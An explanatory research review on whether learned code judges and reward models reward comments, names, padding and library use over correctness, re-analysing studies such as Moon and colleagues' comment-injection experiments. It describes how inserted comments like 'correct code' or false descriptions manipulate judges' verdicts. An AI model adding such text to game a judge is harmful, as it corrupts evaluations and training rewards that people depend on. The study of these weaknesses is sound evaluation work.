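# Do learned judges of code reward comments, readability and library use over correct and efficient algorithms?

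## What is a learned judge of code, and what counts as a surface feature?

A learned judge of code is a trained model that scores or ranks programs. Developers use these judges to pick the best of several candidate programs, compare code-writing models, and provide the reward for training new ones. A judge usually reads a program without running it, so its score can depend on anything in the text, including comments and variable names that don't affect what the program does.

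Take the task of checking whether a list of numbers contains a repeat. Here is a bare Python solution:

```python
def has_repeat(a):
    s = set()
    for x in a:
        if x in s:
            return True
        s.add(x)
    return False
```

And here is the same solution with comments and longer names:

```python
def has_repeat(numbers):
    # Keep every number met so far.
    seen = set()
    for number in numbers:
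        # A number already in the set is a repeat.
        if number in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(number)
    return False
```

Python ignores the comments, and naming a variable `s` or `seen` doesn't affect the result, so both functions take the same steps and return the same answer for every list. A judge should therefore give them equal scores for correctness and for how running time grows with the list, but score the commented version higher for how easily a colleague could maintain it.

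### Two kinds of judge

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to give a verdict, a score or a choice. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of four inputs: the type of evaluation, the criteria, the program or programs to judge, and optionally a reference such as a known working solution. The criteria are written in the prompt, so the same model can grade correctness in one call and readability in the next.

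A reward model outputs one number per answer. Its developers start from a language model and add a small layer that turns the model's internal state into a single score, a construction that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out in detail. They then train it on pairs of answers, each with a label for the better one. Most of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which links scores to choices:

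P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, here two programs for the same task. r(A) and r(B) are their scores from the reward model, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that A wins the comparison. P is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when A leads by 1 point, and 0.95 when A leads by 3. Training minimises −log P for the choices in the data. With natural logarithms, that loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred program leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

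The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves each probability unchanged, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons, not as an absolute measuring device. The formula has no term for correctness, so whether r reflects correctness depends on where the labels came from. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) labelled a program as preferred if it passed every test and as rejected if it failed any. A human labeller, however, may reward a confident answer that is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

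A reward model of this standard type judges pointwise, scoring each program alone. An LLM judge can judge pointwise or pairwise, where it sees both programs in the prompt and chooses one. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on pairs in which one program had passed all its tests and the other had failed at least one. When ten open models graded the programs separately on a scale from 1 to 5, roughly half of the pairs tied. Forcing a choice removes the ties but introduces position bias, a tendency to choose based on the order of the programs. Swapping the order changed accuracy by up to 14%.

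In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang and colleagues concluded that pairwise judging works better for code than scoring each answer separately. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that judges generally did worse in pairwise comparisons. The two results may well both be right, because *CodeJudgeBench* used unit tests and the other study measured agreement with human scores. The choice of format also matters for surface features, because a comment that improves a judge's opinion only slightly may not change a score on a five-point scale but can still decide which of two answers the judge picks.

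People use learned judges instead of running the code mostly because good tests are scarce. He and colleagues give web scraping and training AI models as tasks for which people struggle to write tests. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) add in *Themis* that testing needs self-contained code that runs, and code without outside dependencies is rare in practice. Language models can write the missing tests, but with some loss of quality. Zhu and colleagues trained the same open model with test results as its reward, once on 24,000 contest problems with verified tests and once on a large synthetic set with automatically generated tests. The model averaged 37.0% on four coding benchmarks after training on the verified set and 33.5% after the synthetic set. They also found that choosing among candidate programs with *CodeScaler*, a reward model, took about a tenth of the time needed to generate and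 run tests.

### Correctness, complexity, speed and readability

Functional correctness means the program does what the task asks. Tests check this on only a sample of inputs, so a program can pass them all and still fail on an edge case they don't cover.

Time complexity describes how the running time grows as the input grows. Programmers write it in big-O notation, which keeps the fastest-growing term and drops constant factors. Both versions of `has_repeat` above look up each number once in a set, and a lookup takes roughly the same time on average however large the set is. A list of n numbers therefore costs about n steps, written O(n). Another correct solution compares every pair:

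```python
def has_repeat(a):
    for i in range(len(a)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(a)):
            if a[i] == a[j]:
                return True
    return False
```

On a list without repeats, this makes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, so its complexity is O(n²). A thousand numbers take 499,500 comparisons, and ten thousand take almost 50 million, about a hundred times as many.

Measured speed is the time a program takes on a given machine with a given input, and unlike big-O, it includes constant factors. On a list of three numbers, the double loop may finish first because it doesn't build a set. Measurements also vary from run to run. Paul and colleagues note that rewards based on running time are noisy unless the code runs in a tightly controlled emulated environment. Anyone who says a judge is wrong about efficiency has to specify whether they mean big-O complexity or measured speed, and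 prompts often don't make this distinction. Even He and colleagues, in their list of common criteria, put computational complexity, execution time and memory use under one heading.

Readability is how easily a person can understand the code, and researchers measure it by asking people. *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) used 1,100 samples that humans had rated. One was a well-known compact routine for finding the day of the week, which packs its month offsets into a string of characters. All five developers who rated it gave it 1 out of 5, the lowest mark. Four established readability formulas placed it between the 74th and the 92nd percentile, so automatic measures of readability also need checking. Neither the developers' ratings nor the formulas measure whether the routine returns the right day.

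### Which features belong to the surface

A surface feature is a property of code that can change without changing what the program computes. An edit that changes only surface features is meaning-preserving. Comments are almost always surface features, and so are the names of variables inside a function. The function's name is not one if other code calls it, which is why all the versions above keep `has_repeat`. Most formatting is a surface feature, but Python's indentation can affect the result because it marks where a loop ends. A function that nothing calls is also a surface feature, even if it doubles the length of the file.

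When the question is about efficiency, an edit counts as meaning-preserving only if it also leaves the running time unchanged. The set version and the double loop compute the same answers, but the difference in their running times is not superficial.

That is where library calls and idioms (the customary short ways of writing something in a language) become awkward. Consider two one-line solutions:

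```python
len(set(a)) != len(a)
any(a.count(x) > 1 for x in a)
```

Both lines are correct, compact and idiomatic Python. The line with `set` is O(n), although it always goes through the whole list, whereas the loop could have stopped at an early repeat. The line with `count` is O(n²), because the library call still contains a second loop, which scans the entire list again for each number. A judge that gave high efficiency scores to this style would be right about the `set` line and wrong about the `count` line.

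Using a library can also change a program's speed without changing its complexity. NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays, does its heavy computation in compiled code. Replacing a Python loop with NumPy's `sum` to add up a large array keeps the time complexity at O(n) but usually makes the code run much faster. Adding `import numpy` to a file that never uses NumPy improves neither speed nor complexity. Library use is therefore only sometimes a surface feature, and researchers who add a library call in an experiment have to check what else the call changed before they fault the judge for responding to it.

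### Three claims and the experiments they need

"Learned judges reward comments" can mean several things. In its weakest sense, it means that comments correlate with higher scores. To show this, a researcher collects programs written by people or models and, without editing them, compares the scores of those with and without comments. But careful programmers may write more comments and also make fewer mistakes, so a judge that ignored comments could show the same pattern. Comparing only programs that pass the same tests reduces this problem, though those programs can still differ in length or algorithm.

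Showing that comments cause a change in a judge's score requires changing the comments and nothing else. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, and removed all existing comments. They then added one kind of change at a time, such as a comment claiming expertise or a set of random variable names, and found that these edits changed the judges' verdicts. The design needs incorrect solutions because a comment that simply makes a judge answer "correct" more often would raise accuracy on correct programs, which would look like an improvement if only those were tested.

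It is hard to change only one feature of a program. Moon and colleagues also inserted functions that the program never calls, to make the code look more complex, but they acknowledge that this lengthens the code and so mixes the effect of length with that of apparent complexity. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, avoided this problem by leaving the code unchanged and varying one cue at a time in the judge's prompt. Their method isolates each cue well, but it tests sensitivity to the wording around the code and cannot show how a comment inside the code would affect the judge.

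The strongest claim is that a judge lets comments outweigh correctness. Testing it requires comparing a correct program without comments to an incorrect one with them. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a reward model gives 2.0 to a correct program and 0.5 to an incorrect one when neither has comments. If adding comments raises the incorrect program's score by 0.4, to 0.9, the causal claim that comments raise scores is true, but the correct program still wins. Its probability of being preferred, by the Bradley-Terry formula, falls only from 0.82 to 0.75. If comments add 2.0, the incorrect program scores 2.5 and wins. The same experiment works for efficiency, with a slow correct program in place of the incorrect one.

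The outcome will also depend on how bad the bug is. A judge may score a program that crashes at once far below a correct one, but a program that misses one edge case only slightly below it. A small bonus for comments could then reverse the second ranking but not the first. A useful study therefore reports how often the ranking reverses and for which kinds of errors.

### When a surface cue is fair evidence

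A judge that cannot run code often lacks the information to determine whether it works. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), eight language models judged the correctness of 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, and even the best, GPT-4-turbo, was frequently wrong. On the code-generation problems in *CodeJudgeBench*, the most accurate judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the working program 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but any judge that only reads the code still faces some uncertainty.

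When a judge can't tell whether a program is correct, any feature that correlates with correctness is useful evidence. If half of all submitted programs are correct, and 60% of the correct ones have comments against 40% of the faulty ones, then a program with comments has a 60% chance of being correct. A judge with no better evidence should take that into account. Comments can also help more directly, by stating what a block of code is meant to do. Jiang and colleagues tested the value of comments by removing them from the candidate programs. The average accuracy of twelve judges fell from 70.3% to 69.3%. They call this decline significant, which seems too strong for one percentage point, and two of the twelve judges did slightly better without the comments. Still, the average fell, as one would expect if comments carry some real information.

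This defence has limits. Once a judge can tell from the code that a function is wrong, a comment above it should count for nothing. The defence also depends on comments remaining correlated with good code. Anyone can add comments to a faulty program, and if people or code generators start doing so to score well, judges can no longer use comments to tell good programs from bad ones.

When the question is about overall quality, readability is part of what the judge has to assess. Wang and Barr argue that it matters more now that coding agents write much of the code and engineers increasingly review it. If someone asks an LLM judge which of two correct, equally fast solutions is better, it can reasonably choose the commented one. The same choice would be an error if the prompt asked only about correctness and allowed a tie. It can be hard to tell which criterion a reward model's score reflects,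 since many reward models receive only the task and the program. Paul and colleagues put the criterion into the model's input, so that a user can ask separately about correctness, speed, memory, readability or security. When nobody has specified the criterion, how much weight readability should get is an open question. A team might reasonably accept a slightly slower function that everyone can follow, but it would hardly accept one that returns the wrong answer.

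## Does changing only comments or names change a correctness verdict?

When Moon and colleagues edited only the comments or names in a program, every judge they tested became either more likely or less likely to call it correct. In one of their examples, a Python program is meant to count the prime numbers up to 300 but prints 0 instead of 62. Its search for divisors starts at 1, which divides every whole number, so it never finds a prime. The judge called the program incorrect, but called it correct after the researchers added a comment attributing the code to an expert.

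### 2,000 programs and six edits

Moon and colleagues used 200 problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go) from the AtCoder Beginner Contest, a series of online programming contests. For each problem, they drew one correct and one incorrect solution at random from CodeNet, a large public collection of programs, for a total of 2,000 programs. Every incorrect solution ran but gave a wrong answer. They excluded programs that failed to compile, because those errors are easy to spot. They also excluded programs that exceeded time or memory limits, so the experiment doesn't test judgments of efficiency.

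They tested six edits separately:

- They put the comment "correct code" at the top.
- They put a comment at the top that credits an expert and promises a correct result, chosen at random from ten versions.
- They put a comment at the top that blames a beginner and warns of mistakes, also from ten versions.
- They added two or three comments that describe the program falsely but use words from the problem. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote these, and three of the researchers checked that it hadn't broken the code.
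- They replaced every variable name with 24 random letters.
- They inserted a function that the program never calls, taken from a correct solution to a different problem.

Six general-purpose models judged the programs in all five languages: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 70B and 8B versions of Llama 3.1. The final version of the paper adds two CodeLlama models, which specialise in code, for Python only. The prompt contained the problem, one program, and instructions to reason through the logic, consider edge cases and finish with "correct" or "incorrect". Readability was not among the criteria, so it should not have counted in a program's favour.

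These are the Python results for two of the judges, as the percentage of programs that each one judged rightly:

| Edit | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, incorrect programs | Llama 3.1 70B, correct programs | Llama 3.1 70B, incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 63.1 | 49.0 | 83.5 |
| "Correct code" | 92.2 | 51.0 | 83.3 | 58.1 |
| Expert author | 84.6 | 60.8 | 46.2 | 83.5 |
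| Beginner author | 79.6 | 71.0 | 49.5 | 84.9 |
| False description | 60.5 | 82.5 | 24.5 | 93.0 |
| Random names | 87.3 | 55.4 | 50.0 | 81.9 |
| Unused function | 77.7 | 67.2 | 44.4 | 82.8 |

Before any edit, GPT-4o accepts most of the correct programs but also 36.9% of the incorrect ones. Llama 3.1 70B, also without edits, rejects 83.5% of the incorrect programs and 51% of the correct ones. The "correct code" comment makes both judges accept more programs of either kind, and the false descriptions make both reject more.

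CodeLlama 34B was the extreme case, because the comment influenced its verdicts far more than the code did. With a "correct code" comment at the top, it accepted every correct program and about 98% of the incorrect ones. With a beginner comment, it accepted 46% of the correct programs and 44% of the incorrect ones.

The expert comments had much less effect than "correct code", although all ten versions promise a correct result. This may be because "correct code" closely resembles the requested answer. Testing this would require several short labels with the same meaning, but the researchers used only one.

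None of the four kinds of comment truthfully explains what the code does. The experiment shows that boasts, warnings and false descriptions can change a verdict, but not whether judges reward the ordinary comments that programmers write.

### More lenient, or worse at telling right from wrong?

The largest accuracy drop that Moon and colleagues report for GPT-4o is 26.7 percentage points, from 86.5% to 59.8%, on correct Java programs with false descriptions. The same edit raised its accuracy on incorrect Java programs from 63.3% to 78.5%. GPT-4o rejected more programs of both kinds, so the 26.7-point drop overstates how much worse it became as a judge.

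Editing a program can cause a verdict shift, which is a change in how readily the judge answers "correct", whether or not the code is correct. It can also change discrimination, which is how well the judge separates correct from incorrect code, whatever its general leniency. Averaging the judge's accuracies on correct and incorrect code gives a first idea of which has changed. For GPT-4o in Python, the "correct code" comment lowers the mean only from 73.9% to 71.6%. For Llama 3.1 70B, it raises the mean from about 66.3% to 70.7%, even though the comment carries no information.

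Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, provides a way to measure the two separately. It assumes that the judge gives each program an internal score and answers "correct" when the score exceeds a threshold. Correct programs score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, two quantities describe the judge:

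d′ = z(H) − z(F)

leniency = (z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of correct programs that the judge accepts, and F is the share of incorrect programs that it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first quantity, d′ (read "d prime"), measures discrimination as the distance between the two groups' average scores, and is 0 for a judge that can't tell the groups apart. Leniency is 0 when the judge makes both kinds of error equally often, and positive when it leans towards "correct". Textbooks usually give leniency with the opposite sign and call it the criterion.

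Without edits, GPT-4o has H = 0.847 and F = 0.369 in Python. The z values are 1.024 and −0.335, so d′ is 1.36 and leniency is 0.34. With the "correct code" comment, H is 0.922 and F is 0.490. The z values become 1.419 and −0.025, which puts d′ at 1.44 and leniency at 0.70. Leniency has doubled, while discrimination has hardly moved. The same calculation for every row of the Python results gives:

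| Edit | GPT-4o, d′ | GPT-4o, leniency | Llama 3.1 70B, d′ | Llama 3.1 70B, leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | 0.34 | 0.95 | −0.50 |
| "Correct code" | 1.44 | 0.70 | 1.17 | 0.38 |
| Expert author | 1.29 | 0.37 | 0.88 | −0.53 |
| Beginner author | 1.38 | 0.14 | 1.02 | −0.52 |
| False description | 1.20 | −0.33 | 0.79 | −1.08 |
| Random names | 1.28 | 0.50 | 0.91 | −0.46 |
| Unused function | 1.21 | 0.16 | 0.81 | −0.54 |

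With 200 programs of each kind, the standard error is about 0.14 for d′ and 0.07 for leniency. No change in d′ in this table is clearly larger than chance would produce. For both judges, "correct code" and the false descriptions changed leniency by far more than chance would explain.

The theory's assumption about bell curves could be wrong, but the raw percentages support the same conclusion without it. GPT-4o rejected 15.3% of the correct programs without the comment and 7.8% with it, a drop of about half. Its rejections of incorrect programs fell by about a fifth, from 63.1% to 51.0%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the reductions were 67% for correct programs and 30% for incorrect ones. If the judges had copied the comment's verdict for a random share of programs, both kinds of rejection would have fallen by the same proportion. It looks as if the comment mostly changed verdicts that were already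 close, and a rejected correct program is more likely to be a close case than a rejected incorrect one.

Leniency also explains why the comment lowered the mean accuracy of one judge and raised that of the other. A judge with a given d′ is most accurate on an even mix of correct and incorrect programs when its leniency is 0. GPT-4o was already too lenient, and the comment made it more so. Llama 3.1 70B went from too strict to only slightly lenient. The other judges fit this pattern in Python. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B started out strict, and their mean accuracy rose with "correct code". Gemini 2.0 Flash started out lenient, and its mean accuracy fell.

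Moon and colleagues compare judges by the average size of the change in accuracy, counting rises and falls alike. This is a reasonable measure of instability, but it can mislead when a judge's accuracy starts near 0% or 100%. They conclude that larger models are no more robust than smaller ones, partly because false descriptions changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and Llama 3.1 8B's by only 11.7. But the 8B model initially accepted only 12% of the correct Python programs, so its accuracy on them could fall by at most 12 points, and it fell to 2%. Its smaller average change is therefore poor evidence that it ignored the comments.

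False descriptions seem to make the judge worse at telling correct code from incorrect code, as well as moving its threshold. For GPT-4o, they lower d′ in all five languages, by between 0.16 in Python and 0.41 in Java, while the "correct code" comment changes it by between −0.03 and +0.14. This makes sense because a false description can affect how the judge reads the code. In one case, the judge had correctly explained a program that finds the smallest of five transport capacities. After the researchers added false comments, the judge repeated them in its reasoning and used them to justify the verdict "incorrect".

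Results from a related task support this reading. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 17 language models predict what a program will output. A model can't do better at this by being more lenient, because it has to name the output. Changes to the code's structure and misleading text inside it reduced performance by 23.2% on average, and by 13.8% when the models reasoned step by step. These averages cover both kinds of edit, so they don't isolate the effect of comments, but they do show that edits of this general kind can interfere with following the code.

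### Why a verdict shift matters when only one program has the comment

If every program carried the same comment, a verdict shift would be fairly harmless, because a developer could correct for it by asking for stricter verdicts. The shift becomes a problem when only some programs have the comment.

Suppose a developer has one correct and one incorrect program for the same task and asks a judge about each separately. If the judge accepts only one, the developer takes that one. If it accepts both or neither, the developer tosses a coin. The chance of ending up with the correct program is then

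½ + ½ (H − F)

where H is the judge's acceptance rate for correct programs in the condition of the correct candidate, and F is its acceptance rate for incorrect programs in the condition of the other. This needs no assumption about bell curves. Using the Python results of Moon and colleagues, the chance of choosing the correct program is:

| Which program has "correct code" | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | CodeLlama 34B |
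|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 74% | 66% | 54% |
| Both | 72% | 71% | 51% |
| Only the correct one | 78% | 83% | 61% |
| Only the incorrect one | 68% | 54% | 45% |

Llama 3.1 70B chooses more accurately when both programs have the comment. When only the incorrect program has it, Llama does little better than chance. CodeLlama 34B does worse than chance, so on average the comment outweighs correctness for CodeLlama. GPT-4o still favours the correct program, but picks the wrong one in 32% of cases instead of 26%. A false description can do similar damage when only the correct program has one, reducing GPT-4o's chance of choosing that program to 62%.

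The same shift can distort a comparison between code-writing models. Suppose that two models each solve half of their problems, but only one starts its programs with the comment "correct code". If the judges' verdicts followed the Python results, GPT-4o would accept 71% of the programs from the model that adds the comment and 61% of those from the other. Llama 3.1 70B would accept 63% and 33%.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to newer judges. Moon and colleagues' judges date from 2023 to 2025, and a judge that better separates correct from incorrect programs would have fewer close cases in which a comment could change the verdict. A hypothetical judge might accept 93% of correct programs and 7% of incorrect ones. If the "correct code" comment raised its scores for incorrect programs as much as it raised GPT-4o's, this judge would accept 12% of them, a rise of 5 points compared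 with 12 for GPT-4o. If the increase were as large as Llama 3.1 70B's, it would accept 24%. Better separation reduces the effect of a given score increase on verdicts, but only a new experiment can show how large the increase is for a new model.

### Random names and unused functions

Replacing sensible names with random letters mostly made judges more lenient, the opposite of what we would expect if they rewarded readable code. Moon and colleagues report that 80% of the measured changes from random names were toward "correct". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, accepted 20.7% of the incorrect C++ programs with their original names and 33.3% with random ones. Llama 3.1 70B was less consistent and barely changed in Python.

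The researchers also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the Python programs with random names of 1, 2, 8, 12, 16, 24 or 48 letters. Single-letter names made the judge stricter than the original names did. Names of two or more letters made it more lenient with both correct and incorrect programs, and the effect grew with length. With 24-letter names, its accuracy rose from 79.7% to 84.3% on correct programs and fell from 63.5% to 51.8% on incorrect ones.

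Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may treat long names as a sign of abstraction or sophistication. Judges would then be responding to appearance rather than readability, since people would struggle to follow a program full of such names. Another explanation is that random names make bugs harder to find, and a judge that finds no bug answers "correct". Two observations support this second explanation. Random names lower GPT-4o's d′ in all five languages, by between 0.05 and 0.27. Also, the judge's reasoning about the renamed program went wrong in the example that the researchers examined, whereas in their examples with "correct code" and an expert comment, the reasoning was sound and only the final verdict was wrong.

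Harder-to-find bugs don't easily explain the effect of length, though, because a random name of 8 letters carries as little meaning as one of 48. Longer names also make the whole program longer, which could matter by itself. A control could compare random names with descriptive names of the same length, such as 12 random letters against `longest_path`. Without it, the experiment can't show whether judges give credit for good names, but it does show that removing the names' meaning often made judges more lenient.

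The unused functions raise a similar problem. A single one had no consistent effect across judges. In Python, it made GPT-4o stricter and Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient. The researchers then gave Gemini programs with up to eight unused functions:

| Unused functions | Average length, correct programs | Accuracy on correct programs | Accuracy on incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 327 | 79.7% | 63.5% |
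| 1 | 558 | 81.6% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 579 | 82.8% | 60.3% |
| 4 | 981 | 85.0% | 49.8% |
| 6 | 1,463 | 88.2% | 44.9% |
| 8 | 1,938 | 89.3% | 46.7% |

With eight unused functions added, the programs were about six times as long, and Gemini accepted more than half of the incorrect ones. This was almost entirely a verdict shift. Gemini's leniency rose from 0.24 without unused functions to 0.66 with eight, but it separated correct from incorrect programs about as well as before, with a d′ of 1.18 without them and 1.16 with eight.

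This could reflect a preference for longer code, which Moon and colleagues point out would match the preference for longer answers that other researchers have found in LLM judges. It could also reflect a preference for competent code, because the unused functions came from correct solutions. Padding the programs with the same amount of broken code, or with blank comments, would help to separate the two explanations. Adding a single function had an inconsistent effect, and the researchers suggest that it may make the code look incoherent, which could cancel out the benefit of extra length. Having Gemini write test cases before judging reduced some of the shifts that the six edits caused in its judgments, but did not remove them.

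### When the judge compares two programs

Moon and colleagues' judges saw one program at a time. In the 2026 version of *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang and colleagues showed 26 judges pairs of answers and found that all of them were sensitive to variable names, misleading comments and the order of the answers. Greater accuracy didn't make judges immune to these changes. Small reasoning models such as Qwen3-8B, which work through a problem at length before answering, could judge more accurately than non-reasoning models of up to 70 billion parameters, but they were sensitive too. Because "sensitive" covers small effects as well as large ones, the finding is better evidence of how widespread the problem is than of how severe it is.

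The pairs in the benchmark are also harder to judge than beginners' contest solutions. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus wrote many of the candidate programs, and Jiang and colleagues note that the errors of such models are often subtle. By the reasoning above, this means a surface feature could change the verdict in more cases. Their standard procedure judges every pair in both orders and averages the results, which balances out a preference for the first or second position but not the effect of a comment, since the comment stays with its program in both orders.

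Zhao and colleagues used the same benchmark to test what happens when a note in the judge's prompt favours the first of the two candidates. One note calls the first answer "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second the original draft. Others describe the first answer as confident in tone, more detailed, or consistent with an expert handbook. Each pair is judged twice, with the programs in swapped positions and the note unchanged, so the note favours the correct program in one run and the incorrect program in the other.

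Qwen3-4B, a small open model, judged pairs of generated programs under these conditions. Without a note, it chose the correct program 67.5% of the time when that program came first and 75.4% when it came second. When the first program had the "refined" note, the figures were 76.7% and 65.5%. The note therefore raised accuracy by about 9 points when it described the correct program and lowered it by about 10 when it described the incorrect one. Mean accuracy over both orders hardly changed, from 71.5% to 71.1%. A note about a confident tone had almost the same effect, with a mean of 71.6%.

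So a pairwise judge can also shift its verdicts while still distinguishing correct from incorrect code almost as well, and the mean alone would not show the shift. The shift was much larger for difficult pairs. In the benchmark's code repair task, the judge chooses between two attempts to fix a faulty program. When the incorrect repair carried the "refined" note, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 94.0% on easy pairs and from 54.5% to 36.7% on hard ones. This fits the idea that surface cues affect verdicts mainly in close cases.

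Some notes meant to favor a program had the opposite effect. When Zhao and colleagues described the first program as extended and highly detailed, Qwen3-4B chose it less often, and accuracy fell from 67.5% to 57.6% when that program was the correct one. A note crediting the first answer with rich formatting and entertaining trivia also made the judge less likely to choose it. Gemini, however, became more lenient when the code itself was longer, so the two experiments don't support a simple rule that judges favor longer code. The experiments used different judges, and describing a program as long is different from making it longer.

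A note in the prompt may deserve more weight than a comment in the code. The note comes from whoever runs the judge, and being told that one program is a corrected version of another is a fair reason to expect fewer bugs in the corrected one. A comment by the program's author is weaker evidence, because the author may benefit from a favourable verdict. The judge still erred by relying on the note for pairs that a closer reading of the code could have settled.

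Zhao and colleagues report that their general-purpose Qwen judge gave a verdict in the required form for only about 44% of inputs, compared with about 99% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a model trained for code. The general-purpose judge appears to have been Qwen3-4B. If so, the accuracies above can cover only the pairs it answered, and a note could have changed which pairs it answered as well as which program it chose.

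They also tested a GPT model, but only with the correct answer first, to save money. The formatting note reduced its accuracy at choosing between unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. Without results for the other order, we can't tell whether the judge became worse at recognising correct tests or was avoiding the answer with the note.

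## Do judges treat comments, simplicity or NumPy as signs of efficiency?

There is little good evidence that judges treat comments, simplicity or NumPy as signs of efficiency. Moon and colleagues' results on comments and names don't cover efficiency. The claim that surface features distort judgments of efficiency comes mainly from Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues' *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026). They read 20 of one model's ratings and concluded that comments, readability and libraries such as NumPy had sometimes influenced its choice between programs of different complexity. The five examples they print offer some evidence that the model prefers simple code, but none shows it rewarding comments or NumPy. When other researchers asked judges directly which of two programs was faster, the best judges of 2024 were right about 80% of the time, more often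 than developers.

### How Mokhova and colleagues compared models with experts

Mokhova and colleagues collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ in one of four properties: commenting, modularity (how much the code is split into functions), readability or computational complexity. Seventy-three people with a computer science degree and a background in software engineering rated the pairs on a scale from 0 (strong preference for program A) to 5 (strong preference for program B), with no neutral point. Three of these experts rated each pair.

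The experts often disagreed. For example, one pair contains the same recursive program for Fibonacci numbers with few comments (A) and with many (B). One expert gave the pair a 5 and the other two gave it a 1.

The 1,030 complexity pairs came from public collections of algorithms, and people wrote both programs in each pair. The two programs also differ in length and comments, and sometimes in what they return, so we can't tell which difference led a judge to prefer one of them.

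Thirteen language models then chose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and, in a new session, between the two corresponding programs. The consistency score is the share of cases in which a model's two choices matched. A second score is the share in which the model made the same choice after the researchers swapped the order of the options.

| Model | Description and code choices match | Same choice after the swap |
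|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.25 | 0.63 |

Qwen3-8B looks consistent only because it kept choosing the same position. The consistency score of 0.25 for gpt-5-mini, which Mokhova and colleagues call "GPT-5", is more surprising, because tossing a coin would give about 0.5. The model's choice of code usually contradicted its choice of description. This could happen if it chose the description "less computationally complex code" but picked the shorter, slower program when it was shown the code itself. We can't confirm this explanation from the scores, however, because they combine all four axes.

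Five of the models also rated the pairs on the experts' six-point scale. Mokhova and colleagues compared the ratings in two ways. They measured how far a model's rating of each pair was from the experts' average, and they calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when a model uses each point on the scale as often as the experts do. These are the results for the complexity pairs:

| Model | Average distance from the experts' mean | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
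|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.09 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.30 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.45 | 0.21 |
| gpt-5-mini | 1.71 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 1.92 | 0.71 |

The ratings of gpt-5-mini had nearly the same overall distribution as the experts', but it often rated individual pairs differently. Its ratings were on average 1.71 points from the experts' mean, while two experts differed from each other by 1.67 points on average. Two individuals usually differ more than one individual differs from an average. If the experts' ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a fourth expert would be about 1.4 points from the mean of the other three. By that standard, gpt-5-mini agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. Even a low distance wouldn't prove good judgment, since a model that always gave a middling rating would rarely be far from the mean.

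### Why 20 ratings can't settle the question

To find out why gpt-5-mini disagreed with the experts about complexity, Mokhova and colleagues read its explanations for 20 pairs, drawn at random from those on which at least one expert had disagreed with it. They report that the model sometimes assumed facts outside the problem, such as typical inputs instead of the worst case. It also relied on comments, readability, whether the code was pure Python, and libraries such as NumPy, so it sometimes chose an inefficient program because it looked simple.

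They don't report how many of the 20 explanations mentioned each feature, and a count from so small a sample would be imprecise. If one explanation in 20 mentioned NumPy, the 95% confidence interval for the true share among such disagreements would be about 0.1% to 25%. The sample also leaves out every pair on which all three experts agreed with the model, so it can't show how often these features affected the model's ratings overall.

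The larger problem is that the prompt asked which program the model would "most likely choose in a daily work as software engineer", not which was faster. An engineer with small inputs may sensibly prefer the slower program. The prompt also labelled one program as more computationally complex. A model that accepts the label and still picks the slower program is giving more weight to something other than speed, not mistaking simple code for fast code.

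The wording of the prompt can affect how often a judge picks the faster program. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, trained models to choose between two programs according to a criterion in the prompt. On pairs that differed in speed, leaving the criterion blank lowered a 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy at picking the faster program from 68.8% to 64.5%, and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 69.3% to 60.8%. A judge's choice when asked about "daily work" is therefore poor evidence of which program it would pick as faster.

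An explanation is also weak evidence of what caused a choice. A model can pick a program for one reason and write down another.

### The five printed examples

Mokhova and colleagues print the model's explanation for five pairs, with the experts' ratings and some of their comments. Program A is labeled "more computationally complex" in all five.

| Task | What gpt-5-mini preferred | Its rating | Experts' ratings |
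|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor, first pair | A, repeated subtraction | 0 | 1, 3, 1 |
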